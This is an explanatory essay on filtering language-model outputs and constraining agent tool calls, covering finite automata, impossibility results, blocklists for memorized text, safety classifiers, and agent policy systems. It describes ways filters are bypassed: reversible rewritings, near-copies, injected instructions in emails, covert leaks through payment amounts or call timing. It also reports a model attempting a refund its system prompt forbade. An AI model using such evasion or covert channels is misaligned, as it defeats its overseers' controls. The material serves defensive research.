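A finite automaton can in principle enforce any rule about what a model's output means, but nobody has the list of harmful texts needed to build one, and the automaton may be far too large to build in practice. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, and every finite set of texts is a regular language. An engineer with a complete list of the harmful texts could therefore turn it into a filter automaton that blocks them all.

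### How large the automaton becomes

The size of a filter's smallest automaton depends on how many different situations it has to distinguish. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ different outputs of exactly 100 tokens, but the filter for "bad" needs only four states for texts of any length.

Even a simple rule can require a huge number of states. Suppose a summary may mention each of 30 employees at most once. After a text that mentions Ann and Bob, the filter must permit "Cal" and block "Bob". After one that mentions Ann and Cal, it must do the opposite. Any two sets of names need separate states for the same reason, so the automaton has 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. Storing a 12.5-kilobyte mask for each state would take about 13 terabytes.

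An ordinary program can enforce this rule with 30 bits of memory, one for each name. It could also run 30 small automata side by side, which is safe here because the model can always end the summary without using another name. A rule can therefore be impractical to compile in advance but easy to enforce during generation.

Rules about meaning rarely have such a shortcut. "Take two more" is harmless advice about biscuits but dangerous if the earlier text is about sleeping pills. An automaton would need separate states for all the earlier texts that could change what a later sentence means. A filter automaton also reads only the output, so it can't tell whether "Yes, that's safe" is a good answer or a deadly one, which may depend on the question in the prompt. An engineer could build a new filter for each prompt, but only if someone can specify which answers to that prompt are acceptable.

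### Why nobody can write the list

Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to reveal that its Leeds office is about to close. A blocklist can contain "Leeds is closing" and "the Leeds office will shut". A normalizing transducer can merge different spellings of these phrases, and an engineer could extend it to treat "close" and "shut" as the same word. But the chatbot could still write "I wouldn't sign a long lease in Yorkshire if you work for us". This sentence shares no important word with the blocked phrases, and it gives away the secret only to a reader who knows where Leeds is.

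The company can recognize such a sentence, but it can't list them all beforehand. A longer blocklist catches more wordings but also blocks more harmless texts, such as directions to the office.

Replacing the automaton with a more powerful kind of program doesn't always help. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a program an exact guard if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can write every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the rule forbids it.

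A finite-state filter can exactly enforce a rule against banned phrasings if the phrasings form a regular language. But no filter can exactly enforce a rule against programs that delete the user's files. For any program M, one can write a new program that simulates M and then deletes the files if the simulation ends. The new program is harmful exactly when M eventually stops. An exact filter could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

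The same is true of a rule against false statements in arithmetic with addition and multiplication. If the arithmetic has only addition, an algorithm can decide which statements are true, so an exact guard exists. Whether a rule about meaning can be enforced therefore depends on the rule.

When no algorithm can decide for every text whether it breaks a rule, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, so a guard that never passes a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones. Those blocked texts may together have a tiny probability. For any model and any δ > 0, some finite set of texts has a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in this set never passes a forbidden one, and the probability that it wrongly blocks an output is less than δ.

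Such a guard is an allowlist, so someone has to judge every text on it. This is realistic for a short numerical answer but not for a page of advice.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a length limit. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact guard then exists for every limit, since the set of forbidden texts is finite. But if the rule is undecidable, no algorithm can take the limit and produce the right guard. Even when a guard exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) identify a natural setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable. They conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe by themselves.

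### The theorem of Glukhov and colleagues

Glukhov and colleagues prove a more drastic result, and theirs does apply to outputs of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- If a text is impermissible because of its meaning, any reversible rewriting of it is also impermissible for a reader who can undo the rewriting.
- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that a user describes to it.
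- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which rewritings the user can undo.

Under these assumptions, a filter that classifies texts by meaning must permit either all texts or none. Suppose it permits a text x and forbids a text y. Some reversible rewriting turns y into x, for example the one that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. The model may have produced x by applying this rewriting to y, and the user may know how to undo it. The first assumption then requires the filter to forbid x, which contradicts the supposition that it permits x.

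The theorem of Glukhov and colleagues doesn't conflict with the existence of exact guards for outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues treat a rule as a fixed set of texts, whereas in the theorem, whether a text is permissible depends on what its reader can recover from it. A blocklist still keeps every listed string out of the output, but if the theorem's assumptions hold, no fixed set of strings can match a rule about what the reader learns.

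The proof makes strong assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models often make mistakes when following complicated instructions, though they expect fewer from models with access to software tools. The proof also allows any pairing of texts. If a pairing turns the word "yes" into a long secret document, a user who knows the pairing already has the document, so the output reveals almost nothing. Real users would need a short, general rule that works on texts they haven't seen, and a filter may be able to recognize the results of many such rules.

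The theorem doesn't cover a filter that also reads the prompt, because that filter has access to the user's request. Such a filter still can't determine in general what a program will do. Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting outputs to a set the provider has approved in advance, which prevents unexpected texts but makes the model much less useful.

### The game of Taboo

The theorem concerns the worst case, while *Don't Say It!* shows how much meaning survives a word ban in ordinary use. The paper uses 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, each with a target word and a list of forbidden words. The models had to describe each target in at most 30 words.

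The table shows the results for Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google. To measure whether a description conveyed its target word, the researchers gave the description to a second model, the judge, and asked for the word. They counted the description as successful if the target's first token was among the judge's ten most probable tokens.

| Method | Descriptions that obeyed the rules | Target in top ten, Gemma as judge | Target in top ten, gpt-oss-20b as judge |
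|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| List of forbidden words in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Each finished word checked, with backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |

The bans blocked every forbidden word. The remaining violations were descriptions that contained the target itself, which neither the prompt nor the bans excluded. The filter enforced its rules correctly, but the rules allowed outputs they should have excluded, as did the faulty grammar that turned "4 kg" into "four grams".

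Both judges found the target at least as often after a ban as after an instruction in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a ban pushes the model toward less obvious but more precise wording, while an instruction makes its wording overly cautious and vague. But the evidence that bans work better is weak. With Gemma as the judge, 17.0% and 11.3% correspond to 33 and 22 cards, a difference that could easily be chance. All the success rates are low, and neither judge ever ranked the target's first token highest.

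People did better than the judges, guessing 38.1% of the targets correctly after a ban and 23.4% after an instruction in the prompt. These percentages appear to be about 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, so this difference is uncertain too. People guessed 85% of the targets from careful descriptions by other people and 95% from spontaneous ones.

The results for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, are less consistent. Without its reasoning mode, it used the target word in 17.5% of descriptions under a ban and 3.1% when the rule was in the prompt. When gpt-oss-20b judged these descriptions, it found the target slightly less often after a ban (2.1% against 3.6%). With reasoning, it obeyed the rules more often when they were in the prompt (97.4%) than under either ban (92.3% and 87.1%), again mostly because it gave away the target more often under the bans. Such descriptions may also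 have helped the human guessers.

Banning tokens in advance could block far too much. The card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, forbade the phrase "per la miseria". The program treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words and removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. It removed an average of 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card.

A ban could also make a description wrong while leaving it fluent. With one ban in place, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear.

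The researchers also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts inside Gemma by finding a pattern in its internal activations for each forbidden word and pushing the activations away from it. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, and Gemma as the judge still found 21.1% of the targets, even though this method might seem closer to a filter for meaning. The model also switched out of Italian in about 45% of the descriptions that people read.

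In the game Taboo, players succeed by conveying an idea without using the banned words. This suggests that when a company bans words to suppress an idea, some of the idea often still gets through.

### Near-copies of training text

The best-known test of a perfect word-level filter was an attempt to stop language models from copying memorized passages of their training data, which may be private or under copyright. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a decoder that blocks any token that would complete a listed ten-token sequence from that data.

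Their experiments used GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters and an 825-gigabyte collection of training text. To save space, they listed only sequences that occurred at least ten times in this text. They stored the list in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed sequence but occasionally flags an unlisted one. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes, and including the rarer sequences would have increased its size to 40.5 gigabytes.

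The filter blocked every listed sequence and made the outputs much less similar to the training text. But even without instructions to evade it, the models sometimes produced close copies by misspelling a word, changing the punctuation or spacing, or replacing "and" with "&".

A filter that blocks listed ten-token sequences can still let near-copies through. A model can copy nine tokens, change the tenth, and repeat this pattern. The result is 90% identical to the original but probably contains no listed sequence, because every run of ten tokens includes a changed one. Masking also tends to keep the changes small, because the next most probable tokens often continue the passage in nearly the same way.

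Blocking shorter sequences would make copying harder, but it would also block more common phrases. An engineer could instead compose the list with a transducer that allows a few edits, since the strings within a fixed number of edits of a listed passage still form a regular language. The resulting filter would catch changed punctuation and spelling but not a thorough paraphrase, and the automaton would grow with each additional edit allowed.

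Language models can be far more likely to produce a near-copy of a text than an exact one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B continued a passage from Virginia Woolf's novel *Orlando* exactly with probability 0.000746, or about 1 in 1,300. The probability of a continuation within five edits of the original was 0.408. A filter that blocked only the exact continuation would therefore barely reduce the risk of a recognizable copy. The gap is unusually wide for *Orlando*, but *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) also reports that models memorize more text nearly word for word than exactly, and that copyright law might treat most of these near-copies like exact ones.

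Some newer evidence is more favorable to blocklists. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, tested the same kind of decoder on 100 passages from protected books, using a model that had memorized them. With the passages on the blocklist, the share of each passage's words that the model reproduced in nearly exact stretches of at least 20 words fell from 41.9% to 2.0%. The blocklist did not intervene on any of 850 ordinary prompts.

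These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the measure ignores short stretches and the list covered the works in question instead of only the most frequent sequences. Blocking a token can also stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorized passage. But as Vijayavallabh notes, a blocklist doesn't protect works that aren't on it. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), which describes a system for detecting and rewriting direct quotations, calls removing them necessary but not sufficient, because a model can still paraphrase.

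Vijayavallabh also studies a guarantee that doesn't depend on wording. The provider uses a "safe" model that has never seen the protected works, generates n drafts with it, and shows the user one of them. For any set of texts E,

P(the user sees a text in E) ≤ n · P(one draft is in E)

because the chosen text must be one of the n drafts. E can contain every paraphrase of a novel, even though nobody could list them. To estimate the probability on the right, an auditor only has to recognize such a text when it appears. If none of N test drafts is in E, the probability for one draft is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence. With 64 drafts per answer, the auditor needs 19,200 clean test drafts to bring the limit for the user down to 1%.

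This guarantee depends on the safe model never having seen the protected text. If it has, choosing among n drafts can make a copy up to n times as likely. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models have. Generating 64 drafts also took about 22 times as much computation as a competing method. The 1% limit applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor tested.

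### Learning patterns from a model's mistakes

A filter doesn't have to cover every possible wording if the model usually makes the same few mistakes. The filters that Kim and colleagues learned for workplace summaries exploit this. Each of five models had its own set of filters, learned from 500 of its summaries. The table shows the share of leaking summaries that each set caught on different conversations:

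| Model that wrote the summaries | Caught by all its filters | Caught by its three most active filters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.8% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.6% | 33.3% |

The low figure for Gemma is weak evidence about the method, because Gemma revealed nothing in 98.2% of its summaries. That left few mistakes to learn from and few to catch. With 500 test summaries, the figure is consistent with catching five leaks out of nine.

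Unlike a blocklist of names, these filters can catch the name of an employee who isn't on any list, for instance by matching the "approved by" pattern. They also worked fairly well on other models, catching an average of 68% of their leaks, compared with 83% for the model they were made for.

The learned patterns still concern wording. Most of the leaks were names, and the test counted a summary as a leak only if it contained the exact value of a protected field, such as a name, telephone number or email address. A summary that described someone as "the only night nurse at the Oslo clinic" would have passed, even if every colleague could identify them. The catch rates therefore measure how well the patterns predict a string match rather than how well they protect a person's identity.

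Blocking common mistakes can also make other mistakes more common. When Kim and colleagues applied their method to TypeScript programs written by the smallest Qwen model, the first round of filters reduced one kind of syntax error from 260 of 500 programs to 7, but another kind of error rose from 23 to 51. The researchers therefore learned new filters from the new mistakes, for a total of three rounds. This works when mistakes are accidental and fall into a few clusters. It offers less protection against a user who looks for wording the filters don't cover.

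### Classifiers that read the output as it appears

A neural classifier uses a text's meaning to estimate how likely it is to be harmful. It can recognize paraphrases that no list contains, but it can also misclassify any text, so it doesn't impose a hard constraint on meaning. The system can guarantee that it will block every output that scores above some threshold, but not that every harmful output will score above it.

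A classifier can start checking an answer before the model finishes writing it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks an answer sentence by sentence, and each check takes an average of 36 milliseconds. The average answer in its tests had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. If the model paused for every check, the answer would take 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. If the classifier instead checks each piece while the model writes the next, only the last check adds a delay, as long as each piece takes at least 36 milliseconds to write.

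*Predict, Don't React* (2026) considers classifiers that run alongside the model and judge the text after every token. To stop a harmful text in time, the classifier has to finish before the system shows the next token. The paper measured one token every 9.8 milliseconds for Llama 3 8B and one every 99.2 milliseconds for Llama 3 70B. A check that takes 36 milliseconds would keep up with the larger model, but with the smaller one the system would have to hold back some text.

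Even a fast classifier may detect harm too late, because a harmless sentence can become part of a dangerous answer when combined with later sentences. Avoiding this requires holding back the whole answer.

The error rates depend heavily on the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of classifiers that Anthropic developed to resist attempts to extract harmful information. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't interpret the chemistry well enough. The rates for customers' conversations could be much lower or higher than these rates for exam questions.

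Even a 1.50% false-positive rate may be too high for a popular service. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches every one. If it also flags 1.50% of the harmless outputs, it produces about 150 false alarms for each harmful output it stops. A provider can raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, but some harmful outputs will then get through.

Average error rates are also a poor guide to the harm determined attackers can cause. Amer and colleagues calculate that if a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes harm of at least λ, then the expected harm per use is at least α · σ · λ, however rarely the classifier errs on ordinary outputs. They recommend that a rule about meaning specify an acceptable error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the attackers it is supposed to withstand.

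## Tool calls and fixed formats

Controlling an output's wording comes closest to controlling its effect when the reader is a program. A person can pick up a hint from almost any sentence, but a payment program acts only on text in its own format, and that text determines what it does. Developers give models access to such programs as tools. The model writes a tool call, made up of the tool's name and its arguments, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent is a model that works through a task this way, reading each result before it makes the next call.

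### A payment call

Suppose a company lets a model pay three suppliers, acme, brix and cole, up to 999 euros at a time. A valid call looks like "pay(acme,250)". In this filter automaton, an arc with several characters stands for a chain of single-character arcs:

| State | What it stands for | Arcs | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | nothing written yet | "pay(" to 1 | no |
| 1 | the supplier comes next | "acme,", "brix," or "cole," to 2 | no |
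| 2 | the amount comes next | 1–9 to 3 | no |
| 3 | one digit so far | 0–9 to 4, ")" to 6 | no |
| 4 | two digits so far | 0–9 to 5, ")" to 6 | no |
| 5 | three digits so far | ")" to 6 | no |
| 6 | the call is complete | none | yes |

The automaton accepts exactly 3 × 999 = 2,997 calls. Even if an attacker has taken complete control of the model, no single call can pay anyone else or pay more than 999 euros. This guarantee covers the payment itself as well as the wording of the call, so it depends on the payment program. If a fraudster changes the account number stored under "acme", the same permitted call pays the fraudster.

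The filter also can't check the reason for a payment. A forged invoice can lead the model to write "pay(acme,900)", the same call it would write for a genuine one. The filter doesn't limit the total either, because it starts again with each call, so ten calls can pay out 9,990 euros.

Masking can even create a wrong payment. If the model is writing a payment of 1,250 euros digit by digit, the mask blocks the 0 after "125" and permits only the closing bracket, so the supplier receives 125 euros. If the right supplier isn't on the list, the mask makes the model choose one of the other three. Adding "no_payment" to the permitted outputs helps with a missing supplier but not with the amount, because the model has already begun the call by the time it writes the amount. For payments, it is safer to let the model finish the call and then reject the call if the automaton does not accept it.

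A better-designed tool leaves less for the filter to do. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises developers to make invalid calls impossible to express. Its example of a bad design is a light-switch function with separate "on" and "off" arguments, because a call can set both. The guide also recommends omitting arguments the application already knows. If the software has already found the invoice, the model only has to output whether to pay it, which leaves two possible outputs instead of 2,997.

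### Long lists of permitted values

Xu and Bouyarmane's trie automata, published in August 2026, handle long lists of suppliers or tools by reversing the usual roles in Aho–Corasick string search, so that the model's tokens are the keywords and the list entries are the text to search. Each match means that the token can come next at that point in the entry. The search machine depends only on the vocabulary, so a server can build it once and reuse it for every list. Preparation therefore takes hardly any longer for 10,000 entries than for 10. The finished masks take up 0.9 megabytes for 10,000 entries and 8 megabytes for 100,000.

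Xu and Bouyarmane also measured the throughput of a whole server handling 256 concurrent requests, each choosing from 1,000 tool names. It completed 219 requests per second with the trie, 7.5 with XGrammar and 104 with no filter. The trie was faster than no filter because output stops as soon as a tool name is complete, after an average of 3.2 tokens instead of 8.7.

The 29-fold difference between the trie and XGrammar is weaker evidence about the automata than it seems, because most of it must come from the server software. XGrammar's masks take far less time than the model, so faster masks can't explain a difference that large. The server compiles and tracks an XGrammar grammar separately for each request, but it only has to look up the trie's stored masks.

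### Rules about the order of actions

An automaton can also read whole tool calls, with each call as one symbol. Schneider's two-state example then becomes a rule for agents, "no outgoing message after reading a private file":

| State | On reading a private file | On sending a message | On any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start): no private file read | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: private file read | 1 | blocked | 1 |

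The software that runs the tools can enforce this rule by refusing to run a blocked call. A developer can also keep the model from writing one. OpenAI's interface has a setting that restricts each request to some of the available tools, so the application can track the state and leave out the messaging tool once the state is 1. An automaton with a state for every total from 0 to 5,000 euros would limit how much the payment tool can pay out over many calls.

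The automaton is simple, but it works only if its symbols are defined correctly. Invariant Labs, which makes guardrail software for agents, gives an example rule meant to stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read the user's inbox. The rule recognizes outside addresses with a regular expression that puts "ourcompany.com" inside square brackets. In standard regular expression syntax, the brackets match a single character, so the pattern tests only the first character after the @ sign. It blocks an email to eve@gmail.com but allows one to eve@attacker.com, because "a" appears in "ourcompany".

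Many useful rules also compare values from different calls. For example, a shop may require refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A finite automaton can't have a state for every possible order number. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that records every call and its result and uses a logic solver to check whether the next call would break a rule. With open-weight models, Agent-C checks a call while the model is still writing it and can regenerate a single argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

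In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its system prompt forbade it, and Agent-C blocked the call. Across simulated shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks within the rules.

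The 100% refers to the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them. Their refund rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so on its own it would also permit a refund to someone else's gift card.

### Writing a policy for each task

Whether an agent should be allowed to send money at all depends on what the user asked for, so no fixed rule can determine it. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, with variables for their results. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and can then pay only Acme, and only an amount from that list. This closes part of the gap in the payment example, since the amount now has to match a record.

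Sapien compiles the expression into a nondeterministic automaton and tracks every state the automaton could be in, along with the values recorded on the way to each state. The model that writes the policy normally sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page therefore can't change the policy, unless the user has asked the agent to follow that page.

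To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They checked whether Sapien's policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they chose attacks that misuse the tools a task requires. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks, and the list of tools ruled out 32.4%.

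More than 80% of the attacks that remained on each benchmark were semantic. They usually worked through text the agent was allowed to write, such as a file, a message or its final answer. The policies only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks, but they increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Commands with hidden effects

The text of a call to a payment tool reveals what the call will do, but the text of a shell command often doesn't. A command that runs a Python script can read any file and send it anywhere, and a filter that checks only the command's text can't detect this. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records what the command does, holds back its network requests, and lets the effects become real only if the policy permits them.

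Tether also labels files as public or sensitive and updates the labels as data moves. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and blocks the second. An automaton for this rule would need up to 2ⁿ states for n files, so Tether keeps a table of labels instead.

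The policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so their writers can prove that a policy implies a rule such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". In tests with coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Some false alarms occur because Tether is designed to be cautious. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as copied.

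The perfect score excludes attacks that involve databases or background programs. Tether can block all access to these, but it can't follow their activity in detail. The score also excludes purely semantic attacks. For example, an agent that puts a subtle error into a program it is supposed to edit breaks no rule about the flow of data.

### Telling the agent what to do next

A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent repeating them until it runs out of time. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes monitoring with edit automata, which can also change a call's arguments or insert a request for the user's consent. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) give the agent advice instead. Their system translates a company manual into temporal logic, a notation for rules about order, and then into a finite graph. At each point, the graph shows which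 calls would break a rule and which would bring the task closer to completion.

MENTOR can send this advice to the agent as text. If it has access to the model's probabilities, it can also mask the tokens of forbidden tools and make those of useful calls more likely. On a set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 without MENTOR never got the same task right five times in a row. With text advice, it did so on 76% of tasks, but adding masking lowered this to 43%. Masking helped on another benchmark, where Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to follow the advice.

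The masks treat each argument separately, so they can let through a forbidden combination of permitted values. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before running it.

### What the main providers offer

By late 2026, developers could get masking as a standard feature of commercial models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes a service that compiles a JSON schema, a description of the required fields and their types, into a grammar that constrains Claude's output. The service entered public beta in November 2025 and became generally available in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same method for the arguments of tool calls.

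The schemas can include simple regular expressions, so a developer can require a text field to have one to three digits. They can't include numerical limits. If a developer writes "at most 500", Anthropic's libraries usually remove the limit from the schema and mention it in the field's description, so the limit becomes only a preference. Some of the libraries then check the finished response against the original limit. Recursive schemas, which would need a stack, aren't supported. A request can have at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional arguments, because each optional argument roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space.

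Anthropic lists three cases in which the output may not match the schema:

- Claude refuses the request for safety reasons.
- The response reaches its token limit before it is complete.
- Claude changes the capitalization of a value from a list, for example by writing "Conversation Topic 3" where the list has "Conversation topic 3".

The last exception means a list of permitted values isn't quite a hard constraint. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values and to avoid entries that differ only in capitalization.

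OpenAI has a similar strict mode for tool calls and describes calls without it as "best effort". Strict mode requires developers to mark every field as required and to forbid extra fields. It switches off if a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn. OpenAI's custom tools can also take a regular expression or a grammar written in Lark notation, according to code on Socket, a site that tracks software packages.

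Amazon's Bedrock service also offers schemas and strict tools. AWS warns that compiling a new schema on its first request can take about 90 seconds, and it tells developers to allow enough tokens for the complete output. All these guarantees cover only the form of the output, so a date field will contain a date, but it may be the wrong one.

### Effects on answer quality

Researchers disagree about whether format constraints make a model's answers worse. An influential 2024 study by Tam and colleagues found that they harmed reasoning, and that stricter formats harmed it more. But *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found mistakes in that study's materials. Some prompts told the model to pick one of four choices but listed seven, and some worked examples belonged to a different task.

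Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that structured output reduced the accuracy of every open-weight model tested but left recent closed models largely unaffected. Most of the loss came from the instruction to use a format, and masking added little. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that the same technique can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weak ones. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

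Constraints often help when the answer is short and comes from a fixed list. Xu and Bouyarmane tested six models on four classification tasks, and a constrained method did best in 21 of the 24 combinations. On bank customers' questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 24.8%, mainly because only 6.6% of its unconstrained answers were valid categories. With the trie, every answer was valid, but about three quarters were still wrong.

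In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed letting the model reason freely before the constraint starts. When the model is about to emit the end symbol, the program switches on the mask, and the model adds its answer in JSON. This takes only 5 to 20 extra tokens. The table compares the accuracy of this method with three alternatives:

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON from the start | Free text, second model extracts the answer | Free text, then JSON |
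|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| School mathematics | Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Joining last letters of words | Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Joining last letters of words | Gemma 2 9B | 9.3% | 39.0% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Gemma 2 9B | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 50.5% |

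The "free text" column is misleading because a simple program looked for the phrase "answer is:" and counted the answer as wrong if it was missing. The last two columns use the same reasoning but extract the answer differently, so they show how much of the apparent weakness of free text came from extraction. The fairer comparison is between JSON from the start and the last column, where reasoning first is better in five rows and equal in the sixth.

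A mask that starts too early can interrupt the model's reasoning. When Nguyen and colleagues also let an opening brace switch the mask on, this interruption cut accuracy on school mathematics by more than 30%. Anthropic warns of a different problem with Claude, which may refuse a request if a JSON field asks for step-by-step reasoning.

The filter also doesn't check what the model writes while reasoning freely. This is harmless if the application passes only the JSON to the payment program and discards the rest, but users who can read the reasoning may see text the filter would have blocked.

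### Free text in a permitted field

Suppose the payment tool also has a field for a note of up to 140 characters to the supplier. The automaton can enforce the length and rule out unusual characters, but the model can still write an insult or a customer's password in the note. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* documentation shows how to exclude particular strings from such a field, but like any blocklist, this misses paraphrases.

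A classifier can judge the note's meaning, but it will sometimes be wrong. Sapien can also ask a second model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool every such check. One of the attacker's goals was to make a summary of interview feedback report a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". No rule about which tools the agent may use can prevent this, because the agent has to write the summary anyway.

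Removing the note is the only sure way to keep a password out of it. Even then, the model can choose among 2,997 payments, which can convey about 11 bits. For example, a dishonest supplier who receives 417 euros could learn that a customer's card has the security code 417. Tiffany and colleagues point out that an agent can also leak information through the order and timing of permitted calls.
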